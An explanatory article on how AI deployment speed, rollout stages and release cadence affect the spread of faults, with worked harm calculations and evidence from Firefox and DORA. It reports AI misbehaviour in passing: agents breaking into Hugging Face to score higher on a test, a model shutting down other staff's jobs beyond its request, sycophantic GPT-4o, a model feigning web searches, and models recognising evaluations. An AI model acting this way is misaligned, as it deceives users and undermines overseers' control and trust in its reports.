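# Slowing or speeding up AI deployment: how faults spread, and whether developers can hold back together

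## What does it mean to slow down or speed up AI deployment?

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether the users are the public, a few chosen customers or the staff of the company that built it. People who want AI companies to release their systems more slowly argue that a fast release carries errors to many users before anyone notices them. Those who favour speed answer that developers find errors through wide use and repair them through frequent releases. "Slower" can refer to several things in this dispute, and a developer can slow one of them without changing the others.

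### From training to general release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after taking it through all the usual stages, starting with training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes training on filtered data followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. A developer can pause as early as this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

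The next stages are testing and internal use. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before staff could use it. The company then restricted internal use for a period before making Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It also paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new safeguards.

A company's own use of its model counts as deployment because the model is doing real work. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish development, when the tool is not yet operational, from internal deployment, when it performs tasks and produces value but only inside the organisation that made it. They add that internally deployed systems often have fewer safeguards than the public version and far more access, for instance to the company's code or to the systems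 that launch training runs. A fault can therefore do damage before the model has any customers.

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a 24-hour hold before staff could use a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Previously, staff could use a snapshot (a copy of the model saved partway through training) as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. During the hold, a small team ran about a dozen quick checks and found no reason to stop, so internal use began on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards, in monitored use by staff. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down all the similar jobs that other people were running. Anthropic still considered the hold worthwhile and plans to repeat it, but a day was too short to show how the model behaved in long sessions of real work.

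Outside users then get access, usually in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers "in the coming days". The company reserved the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Developers can also offer limited and general access at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names in June 2026. Fable 5 was released to everyone with safeguards, and Mythos 5 was released to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted.

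Deployment continues after general release. By the end of September, OpenAI had added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A developer can hold back for more testing before each new use of an existing model, just as it can before each update. But a delay only protects people the model hasn't reached yet. Holding back the general release for a month protects the public for that month, but does nothing about a model already running on the company's own servers.

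### Three speeds

Release cadence is how often a developer brings out a new version. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a 5.1 in between, making three versions in five months.

Rollout speed is how quickly one version goes from its first users to all of them. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on a Thursday and finished the next day.

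Development pace is how fast the capabilities of new models advance. It counts models that the public never sees.

These can change independently. For example, suppose a company sells an assistant that drafts letters, and the company uses a fixed test to track its models' abilities.

| Case | New version every | First users to all users | Gain on the test in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 weeks | 10 days | 10 points |
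| Faster cadence | 2 weeks | 10 days | 10 points |
| Faster rollout | 4 weeks | 1 hour | 10 points |
| Faster development | 4 weeks | 10 days | 20 points |

The company can double its cadence by dividing the same year's improvements into 26 small releases instead of 13 larger ones. It can speed up the rollout by sending each version to everybody at once, without changing what it builds or how often it releases. If its researchers find a better training method, users still get 13 versions a year at the old rollout speed, each with twice the improvement. The company might also keep the better models for its own staff, so that development speeds up but customers see no change.

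In practice, the speeds constrain one another. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guidance chapter for engineers who run large services, points out that a team releasing daily cannot give each version a week's trial if it runs one trial at a time. The letter-writing company would hit this limit if it moved to weekly releases, because its ten-day rollouts would overlap. The chapter also gives reasons to release often. Each release then contains fewer changes, so it is easier to withdraw, and repairs reach users sooner. Cadence may hardly apply to systems used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper note that these systems have no customers who need stable versions, so staff can adjust them continuously.

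### What counts as a fault

Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's engineers assume that any new release may contain a bug and that some bugs appear only once real users have the release. The same caution applies to AI, but an AI system can have faults in more places. A fault here means a defect in the model, the software around it or its safeguards that can cause unwanted behaviour.

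Some faults come from training. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the behaviour was in the model itself, engineers could not fix it by correcting a line of code. OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the older version.

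Other faults make the answers users receive worse without changing the model itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes errors in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another case, in the company's programming tool. In March 2026, to save money when users resumed a session after more than an hour away, engineers had the software clear the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued working without its earlier reasons for what it was doing, and it seemed forgetful to users.

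Even a sentence of plain English can be a fault of this sort. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the same tool an instruction telling the model, among other things, to keep most final answers under 100 words. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Safeguards can also fail. The best-known failure is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to extract harmful help by getting around a model's training to refuse. Developers back up that training with further safeguards, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous material. A safeguard can also go wrong by blocking too much. Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on certain topics to a less capable model, and Anthropic said at the launch that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.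 The company deliberately made them strict so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, which meant that some users got a worse answer to a harmless question.

### Taking a release back

Most people use AI models that run on computers the developer owns or rents. The user sends a request over the internet, and the developer decides which version answers it. This lets the developer roll back a model by withdrawing one version and restoring an earlier one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

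A developer can also remove a hosted model altogether. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* reports that a US government directive called for the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a week after their launch. Montti's (2026) *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that Fable 5 was back on 1 July with a new classifier and new usage limits. A rollback cannot undo the effects of the faulty version, such as someone having quit a job on a sycophantic model's encouragement.

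Open-weight models lack even this remedy. A model's weights are the files of numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish theirs for download. After that, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, the models "cannot be recalled", and users can get past the built-in safeguards by jailbreaking or by fine-tuning (further training on new data). The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people delete the old one. Waiting is therefore useful only before publication, when the developer can still release the model gradually by hosting it or lending it to testers.

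### Four ways of going slower

A staged rollout slows only the spread of a version. The developer gives it to a small share of users, compares the results with those of everyone else, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Google calls this canarying. *Statement 35* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to apply strategies for phased rollout of AI systems, and suggests starting with a subset of users to detect issues before full deployment.

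News reports also call the release of Astra "phased", though its first phase had a different purpose. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got the model first so they could address their own vulnerabilities, and compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Giving defenders a head start is a good reason for delay when a model can find unknown security flaws. But businesses chosen for that purpose don't represent all users, and Google recommends a trial large and long enough to represent the full deployment. A fault that appears mainly when teenagers or lonely people use a chatbot may well not show up among corporate security teams.

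A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a stated activity, and its effects depend on which activity stops. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a pause on improving the most capable models, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Capabilities would stop improving, while deployment would continue and perhaps grow. A milder option in the paper would reserve roughly 70% of computing power for customers and a further share for safety research, and let development continue on the rest.

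That milder option is an example of pacing, which slows the advance of capabilities without stopping it. The AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that companies should instead take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had used "slowing down" more broadly, to cover a general loss of speed, a shift of effort towards less risky research, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there was strong reason to think them safe. Amodei's narrower sense is more useful here, since a company can agree to pacing while refusing a pause.

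In a coordinated slowdown, several developers delay or limit the same activity on shared terms. That activity can be training, internal use or public release. When one company pauses its own training, as OpenAI did in July, the slowdown is not coordinated.

The calls for restraint from AI companies and their staff in 2026 mostly concern development pace. Altman spoke of having to "pace the rate of AI development", Amodei wants to slow the improvement of capabilities, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked in an open letter for the tools to pace automated AI development. The argument about bugs that spread before anyone notices mainly concerns release cadence and rollout speed, so it does not by itself support these calls. A slower public rollout would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A company could also halve its development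 pace and still send a faulty update to all its users in an afternoon.

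## How does a faster rollout carry a fault to more people?

The argument that speed spreads errors is at bottom a calculation. A fault does harm when someone uses the faulty version and that use goes wrong. For any one stage of a rollout, then:

*harm = sessions per day on the faulty version × chance of harm per session × days in that stage*

The total harm from a release is the sum of the harm at each stage until the developer has rolled it back. Sending a version to everyone at once makes the number of sessions large from the start, but it can also reduce the number of days before the rollback, because with more users somebody notices the fault sooner.

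Google's simple model leaves out this second effect. It assumes that detecting a fault and rolling it back take about the same time however many users have the new version, so the harm is proportional to the traffic exposed. If a version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the whole service fails 1% of requests instead of 20%. Google concedes that the model has "clear flaws" and offers it as a starting point. Google's model suits faults that automatic monitoring detects quickly at any scale, such as a server returning errors. It is less suited to an AI system that gives bad advice in one conversation out of thousands, because the developer may only find out as complaints add up.

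### A worked example

Suppose an AI assistant handles 100 million sessions a day. Users report 1 in every 100 harmed sessions, the company acts after 50 reports, and a rollback takes one day, about as long as OpenAI needed for GPT-4o. The other numbers are invented.

If the company releases a version to everyone at once, a fault that harms 1 session in 10,000 harms 10,000 sessions a day and produces 100 reports a day. The fiftieth report arrives after 12 hours, when 5,000 sessions have already gone wrong. Another 10,000 go wrong during the rollback, for a total of 15,000.

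Now suppose the company first tries the version on 1% of sessions for a week. It receives about 7 reports, too few to trigger action, so it widens access to everyone. The remaining 43 reports come in within hours, and the total is again 15,000 harmed sessions. If the company stayed at 1% until the fiftieth report, that would take 50 days, and the fault would harm 5,100 sessions.

| Fault harms | Rollout | Time to 50th report | Harmed by then | Harmed during rollback | Total harmed |
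|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Everyone at once | 12 hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% for a week, then everyone | 7.4 days | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% until found | 50 days | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 100 | Everyone at once | 7 minutes | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,005,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% until found | 12 hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The number of sessions harmed before the fiftieth report is the same in every row. If users report one harmed session in 100, it takes 5,000 harmed sessions to produce 50 reports, and the speed of the rollout only changes how soon that happens. A slow rollout reduces the harm during the rollback, when the company knows about the fault but users still have it. For the common fault, that means 990,000 fewer harmed sessions.

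A short trial therefore catches common faults and misses rare ones. In this example, a week on 1% of sessions produces 50 reports only if the fault harms at least 1 session in about 1,400. Extending the trial until it finds very rare faults isn't practical. A fault that harms 1 session in 10 million would take 137 years to find at 1%, compared with 500 days at full release.

A faster rollback can prevent much of the harm that a slower rollout would. If the company could withdraw the version in an hour instead of a day, the rarer fault would harm about 5,400 sessions after an immediate full release, nearly as few as in the 50-day trial. The common fault would still harm about 47,000.

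The examples so far assume that users report harm on the day it happens. If the harm instead takes 30 days to show, as it might with bad advice about a contract, immediate full release of the rarer fault causes harm in 315,000 sessions, while staying at 1% until the fault is found causes harm in 8,100. A one-week trial doesn't help either, because the company would widen access about three weeks before the first report. The case for a slow rollout is much stronger when harm shows late, but the rollout has to last longer than the delay.

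### Widening access step by step

Most staged rollouts have more than two steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from the ride-hailing company Uber. Its example schedule gives a new feature to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day at each step. With the fault that harms 1 session in 10,000, this schedule would produce 26 reports in the first three days, and the fiftieth report would come about halfway through the fourth. If the company stopped widening access at that point, with half the users on the new version, the fault would harm 10,000 sessions in total instead of 15,000.

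Zhao and colleagues point out that, on a fixed timetable, the absence of an alert may just mean that too few people have used the feature to trigger one. They compare this approach with two alternatives. One adjusts each step so that the trial collects enough data to detect a drop of a chosen size. The other widens access as fast as it can while keeping the estimated risk of exceeding a set amount of harm below a limit.

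They tested these on real data from a harmless Uber release, after artificially worsening one group's results by about 5% on average. A slower timetable found the problem after 58 hours on average and a faster one after 52, but both needed about 11,000 observations. As in the invented example, speed changed the time to detection far more than the amount of evidence needed. The risk-based method found the problem after 44 hours. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix also decides by evidence. Its engineers can check the tests continuously without raising the rate of false alarms, so software stops a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

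A trial needs many more users to detect a small problem than a large one. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft releases software through a series of "rings", starting with a few hundred employees and ending with the public. The number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the change to be detected, so detecting a 0.5% change takes 400 times as many users as detecting a 10% change. In practice, engineers can detect only changes of about 10% or more in the early rings, such as a sharp rise in crashes, but can detect changes of about 0.5% in the public ring.

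More time does not necessarily make up for a small ring. In the earliest ring for Office 365, a week was enough to detect a 10% change in a crash measure. A second week added only about 20% more users, mostly because the same people kept coming back, and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8%.

Early users also differ from later ones. Microsoft's employees use its products in similar ways, and the outsiders who volunteer for early versions tend to be enthusiasts. When Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android, most of the volunteers who commented liked it. But measurements showed that while it helped the roughly 30% of users who edited documents, people who only read them engaged less. An AI company can expect a similar bias if it tries a model on its own staff or relies on the users who choose to complain.

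A gradual rollout can also make things worse. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025), a blog post by a reliability engineer, considers a fault that nobody notices until the rollout is over. Errors that rise gradually over several days are harder to trace to the release than errors that jump when everyone receives the new version at once. In the example above, one extra day of searching while everyone has the faulty version would add 10,000 harmed sessions, bringing the week-long trial's total to 25,000, against 15,000 for immediate release. Widening access one region at a time avoids much of this problem, because engineers can compare regions.

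### What a trial without failures proves

If a trial of *n* uses turns up no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule assumes that each use fails independently with probability *p*, so the chance that all *n* uses succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

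A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which at 100 million sessions a day would mean up to 300,000 failures daily. Running the new version on 1% of sessions for a week gives 7 million trials. If none fails, the upper bound falls to about 1 in 2.3 million, or about 43 failures a day after full release.

That bound assumes the company notices every failure. If users report only 1 in 100 failures, a week with no reports shows that the failure rate is below about 1 in 23,000, which still allows up to about 4,300 failures a day. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for these researchers, gives the rule of three and advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

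The bound is also looser for small groups of users. Drug-safety specialists can apply the rule separately by age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 7,000 of the 7 million trial sessions involve teenagers in distress, finding no failures in those sessions bounds the failure rate for that group at only about 1 in 2,300, even with perfect detection.

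Applied in reverse, the rule shows the limits of a small trial when even one failure would be too many. A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million sessions has a 95% chance of happening at least once within 30 million. A full release reaches 30 million sessions in about seven hours, while a 1% trial takes 30 days. The trial delays the failure, but prevents it only if developers learn enough in the meantime to fix the fault first.

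In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to find such failures before release. They note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Their method estimates the probability that each prompt would produce a bad answer if asked repeatedly, rather than only checking whether it did so once. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small set to a large one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether to hold back a release, though a tenfold error is large if the decision is close.

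The method and the rule of three both assume that the test prompts resemble the ones real users will send. Testing a model on a thousand exam questions without finding a fault gives no upper bound on how often it will mislead someone about their medication. Repeated sessions with the same few users aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of sessions with different users. Conditions can also change during the trial. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of trial releases of machine-learning models whose incoming data keep changing, since most of the literature concerns ordinary software.

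AI models can often recognise when they are being tested, a problem ordinary software doesn't have. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 its own transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. It classified 99% to 100% of the traditional evaluations correctly and mistook about 5% of real conversations for evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

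To get round this, the OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. The new model classified these replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. But the replays underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 replies per 100,000, and the true rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the replay software and the live system.

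Even checking real traffic after release can miss rare faults. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends using simulated deployment alongside red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

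### How often versions come out

Everything so far concerns one release. Release cadence raises a different worry, which is that new faults arrive before anyone has found the old ones. A theorem from the study of queues, Little's law, makes this precise. In the long run, the average number of customers in a bank equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. Undetected faults work the same way:

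*undetected faults in service = (faults per release ÷ days between releases) × average days to detect a fault*

Suppose each release contains 2 faults and the developer takes 30 days on average to find each one. At any given time, users face an average of 0.67 undetected faults if releases come every 90 days, and 6 if they come every 10 days.

In the earlier example, a fault that takes 30 days to produce 50 reports at full release harms about 1 session in 600,000, or 167 sessions a day. Six such faults would harm 1,000 sessions a day, and 0.67 would harm about 110.

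But if the developer divides the same changes among nine times as many releases, each release should contain about a ninth as many faults. The average is then 0.67 again, so the faster cadence does not increase it. People who favour frequent releases usually have this case in mind. They would add that a small release leaves fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong. If that cut the detection time to 15 days, the average would fall to 0.33.

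People who worry about frequent releases assume that the releases don't shrink in proportion, or that each change gets less care. If hurried testing doubles the number of faults per change, the average rises to 1.33. If the company releases nine times as often because it is making nine times as many changes, the average rises to 6. In that case the underlying cause is faster development, and going back to quarterly releases would only group the same faults into fewer, larger releases.

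Evidence from ordinary software can partly answer whether smaller releases have proportionally fewer faults, but there are reasons to expect AI to fit the pattern less neatly. Even a very small release can contain a fault, like the one-sentence instruction that made Claude Code perform worse in April 2026. Other faults come from combinations of changes, like the several GPT-4o changes that had each looked beneficial alone. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes the same problem in the computing systems that run AI models. Vashishtha, who manages releases for large groups of AI chips, recalls a change to a power limit that passed every component test, then slowed a standard training benchmark by 5%. Smaller releases help engineers find which change caused such a fault, but don't stop the changes from interacting once they are all in place.

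### Many products, one model

A single AI model often runs inside many companies' products. When its developer releases a faulty version, all of those products can receive the fault at once, even if each company introduces its own updates carefully.

Faults can also take longer to detect when many products share a model. Suppose the 100 million daily sessions are spread evenly over 100 products, and each product's owner waits for 50 reports about that product before acting. The fault that harms 1 session in 10,000 produces one report per product per day, so nobody acts for 50 days, and the total reaches 510,000 harmed sessions instead of 15,000. If the companies pass their reports to the model's developer, the total falls back to 15,000. In this example, sharing reports helps far more than the one-week trial did.

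Researchers call reliance on the same or similar systems algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it but leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would, because the organisations' failures coincide.

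Using models from different companies may offer less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

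Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap must come from reasonable agreement among the models that some applicants didn't suit the job, so the gap overstates the harm from shared errors.

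*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study measures error as the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who independently guessed close to 50% every time would score a correlation near 1. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement is expected from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. Random choice is also a low baseline for the multiple-choice result, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

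Shared errors matter more for faults with a common source, such as the same training data. They are not evidence that a bad update to one company's model spreads to its rivals' models. Shared errors also make faults harder to detect, because developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and the grader can miss faults that both models have. Kim and colleagues found that these graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

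### Harm that outlasts a rollback

The calculation so far stops when the developer restores the old version. Stopping there is reasonable for a garbled reply that the user ignores, but wrong for computer code, which people put into programs and may run for years.

Suppose each harmed session leaves one piece of flawed code in use for 200 days. With the rarer fault, immediate release leaves 15,000 such pieces behind, and staying at 1% leaves 5,100. The rollback stops the model from writing more flawed code but does not remove what is already in use. The remaining risk then depends on how quickly people find and replace that code, which can be hard if they never recorded which version of the model wrote it. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that engineers around the world who rely on the same assistants may receive similar code, and so introduce similar security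 weaknesses at several large technology companies. An attacker who found one such weakness could then exploit it in many places. The paper raises this as a possibility but does not measure it.

Harm can also grow faster than the number of users. Google's *Testing for Reliability* sorts faults by "order". Most bugs are first-order, meaning that a request fails and doubling the traffic doubles the failures. With a second-order fault, one user's request damages data that another user may later see. The harm then depends on pairs of users, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the harm. Moving such a fault from 1% of traffic to all of it would multiply the harm by about 10,000.

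When a rollout grows at a steady percentage rate, Google's engineers can estimate a fault's order by multiplying the current rate of problem reports by the time traffic takes to grow 2.7-fold, then dividing by the total number of reports so far. For example, if traffic takes a day to grow that much, 50 reports have come in, and new ones are arriving at 100 a day, the estimated order is 2. An AI agent that writes to a shared database or code library could plausibly have faults of this kind, and a small first stage protects against them far more than the simple calculation suggests.

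### Repairs travel at the same speed

A slow rollout may also prolong harm when the new version repairs an old fault. Vashishtha points out that a fix for a known hang in his chips helps only the machines that have received it, and his team takes two weeks to update everything, region by region. One rollout stopped automatically because too many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours before the update reached them, and the rollout finished nine days later.

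Suppose the version that everyone already uses has a fault that harms 1 session in 10,000, and the company has a repair. If the company releases the repair evenly over two weeks, half the users are without it on average, and the old fault harms 70,000 more sessions than if everyone had received the repair immediately. If the immediate release introduced a new fault of the same severity, that fault would harm only 15,000 sessions.

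A short trial is a better compromise. Testing the repair on 1% of sessions for a day lets the existing fault harm about 9,900 more sessions, because the other 99% wait a day longer for the repair. If the repair contains a new fault that harms 1 session in 100, the trial prevents harm to 990,000 sessions. On average, the trial therefore prevents more harm than it causes if more than about 1 repair in 100 has a fault that serious. The more harm the existing fault is doing, the riskier a repair has to be to justify the trial.

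If repairs go out only with scheduled releases, a fault stays in service after its discovery until the next release. That wait averages 45 days on a 90-day cycle and 5 days on a 10-day cycle. With this wait added to the 30 days of detection, Little's law gives an average of 1.67 unrepaired faults on the slow cycle and 0.78 on the fast one, provided the faster releases are proportionally smaller. If they still contain 2 faults each, the fast cycle averages 7 unrepaired faults. A developer that can send out urgent repairs between scheduled releases avoids most of the wait without speeding up everything else.

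## Does releasing software more often make it less reliable?

Many software companies have shortened their release cycles, and the best-studied example is Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Mozilla released a new major version about once a year until March 2011, then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. It argued that small, frequent releases improved quality and brought users new features sooner. Researchers could compare the same organisation and product before and after the switch, instead of comparing different companies.

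### Firefox before and after the switch

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared two major Firefox versions from the old release schedule with five from the new one, all released in 2010 and 2011. It used the browser's automatic crash reports and the bug reports linked to those crashes.

Users of the six-weekly versions did not report significantly more bugs after release, and the number of crashes per day was similar. The researchers divided each version's bug count by the length of its release cycle, since people find more bugs in a version they use for a year than in one they use for six weeks. The result may mean that smaller releases contain proportionally fewer bugs, or that the next version arrived before users had found all the bugs in the last one. The study also compared so few major versions that it could have missed a moderate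 difference.

After the switch, the median time developers took to repair a bug fell from 16 days to 6, but they repaired a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing. Khomh and colleagues suspect that more reports arrived than the staff could sort through in a short cycle. The speed-up may also be smaller than it appears, because the comparison counts only repaired bugs. The last six-weekly version studied came out the day before the crash data ended, so its slowest repairs may be missing.

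One clearly unfavourable result was that when the newer versions crashed, they did so sooner after the user had started the browser. This measure covers only sessions that ended in a crash, so it doesn't mean that crashes became more common. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was weaker quality control or just one or two unusually severe bugs.

Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, extended the study and discussed the results with Mozilla staff. They reported the same main findings, and also that developers were postponing harder bugs to later releases. This helps explain why the typical repair got faster while the share of bugs repaired fell. They used the same crash data, so the extension is not an independent replication.

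Faster repairs did not necessarily reach users faster, either. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) compares 72,114 Firefox issue reports from before and after the switch to rapid releases. Developers resolved issues sooner under the new schedule but took longer to include the finished repairs in a release. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found that developers prioritised the backlog under the old schedule and issues resolved in the current cycle under the new one.

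Under Firefox's new schedule, each version spent 18 weeks in testing before general release, six in each of three test channels. About 100,000 people used the first channel, 1 million the second and 10 million the third, and the finished version went to more than 100 million. Mozilla could release every six weeks because it had four versions at different stages at once. It released more often while keeping a long staged rollout, so the Firefox studies are not evidence that six weeks of testing is enough.

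Urgent repairs sometimes skipped part of this process. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) examined these cases at Mozilla and found that the patches that introduced new faults tended to be larger than the others. This is a reason to worry about the size of an urgent change as well as the speed at which it is made.

In a broader comparison, van Deursen, Gousios and their colleagues studied 611 teams at the bank ING, some releasing quickly and others slowly. Rapid releases missed their planned dates more often but by less time, and the software tended to have more thorough tests and simpler code. The study had no clean before and after, so frequent releases may have encouraged those habits, or teams with good tests may have found it easier to release often.

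### Are fast teams also stable?

DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, is a Google Cloud research programme that has studied software teams for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It measures a team's speed, which DORA calls throughput, in three ways:

- how long a finished change takes to reach live service
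- how often the team deploys
- how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment

It measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate intervention (the change fail rate) and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

DORA sorted the teams into seven groups. Two groups, which together included about 40% of respondents, were stable and faster than average. Another 15% of respondents worked in teams that were stable but slower, and 7% in teams that were slow and unstable, though their products succeeded. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth".

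The survey supports a narrower claim, that some teams are both fast and stable. It can't show that a slow team would remain stable if it sped up. Good automated tests, for instance, can make a team both faster and more reliable, so a team that copies only the speed might have more failures. Before-and-after comparisons can have a similar problem. Khomh and colleagues mention Escrow.com, where defects fell by 70% after the company moved to two-week cycles, but the company had also reorganised its teams and changed several other practices.

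DORA's measures also favour fast teams. Recovery time counts towards speed, so a team that recovers quickly looks faster. The change fail rate is a proportion, which can hide how many failures users experience. Suppose one team deploys 4 times a month and 10% of its deployments fail, while another deploys 200 times and 2% fail. The second team's fail rate is a fifth of the first's, but it has 4 failures a month where the first has 0.4. Its users may still be better off if its failures are smaller and it repairs them in minutes, but the fail rate doesn't measure either of those things.

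### What happened when teams adopted AI

The 2024 DORA survey found that teams using more AI delivered less and had more failures. According to *AI Impact Brief*, a vendor's summary, each 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability. The summary's explanation is that AI makes code easier to produce, so developers put more of it into each change, and larger changes are riskier to deploy.

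In 2025, the relationship between AI adoption and throughput turned positive, but adoption was still associated with more instability. By then, 90% of respondents used AI in their jobs, for a median of two hours a day (RedMonk, 2025). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

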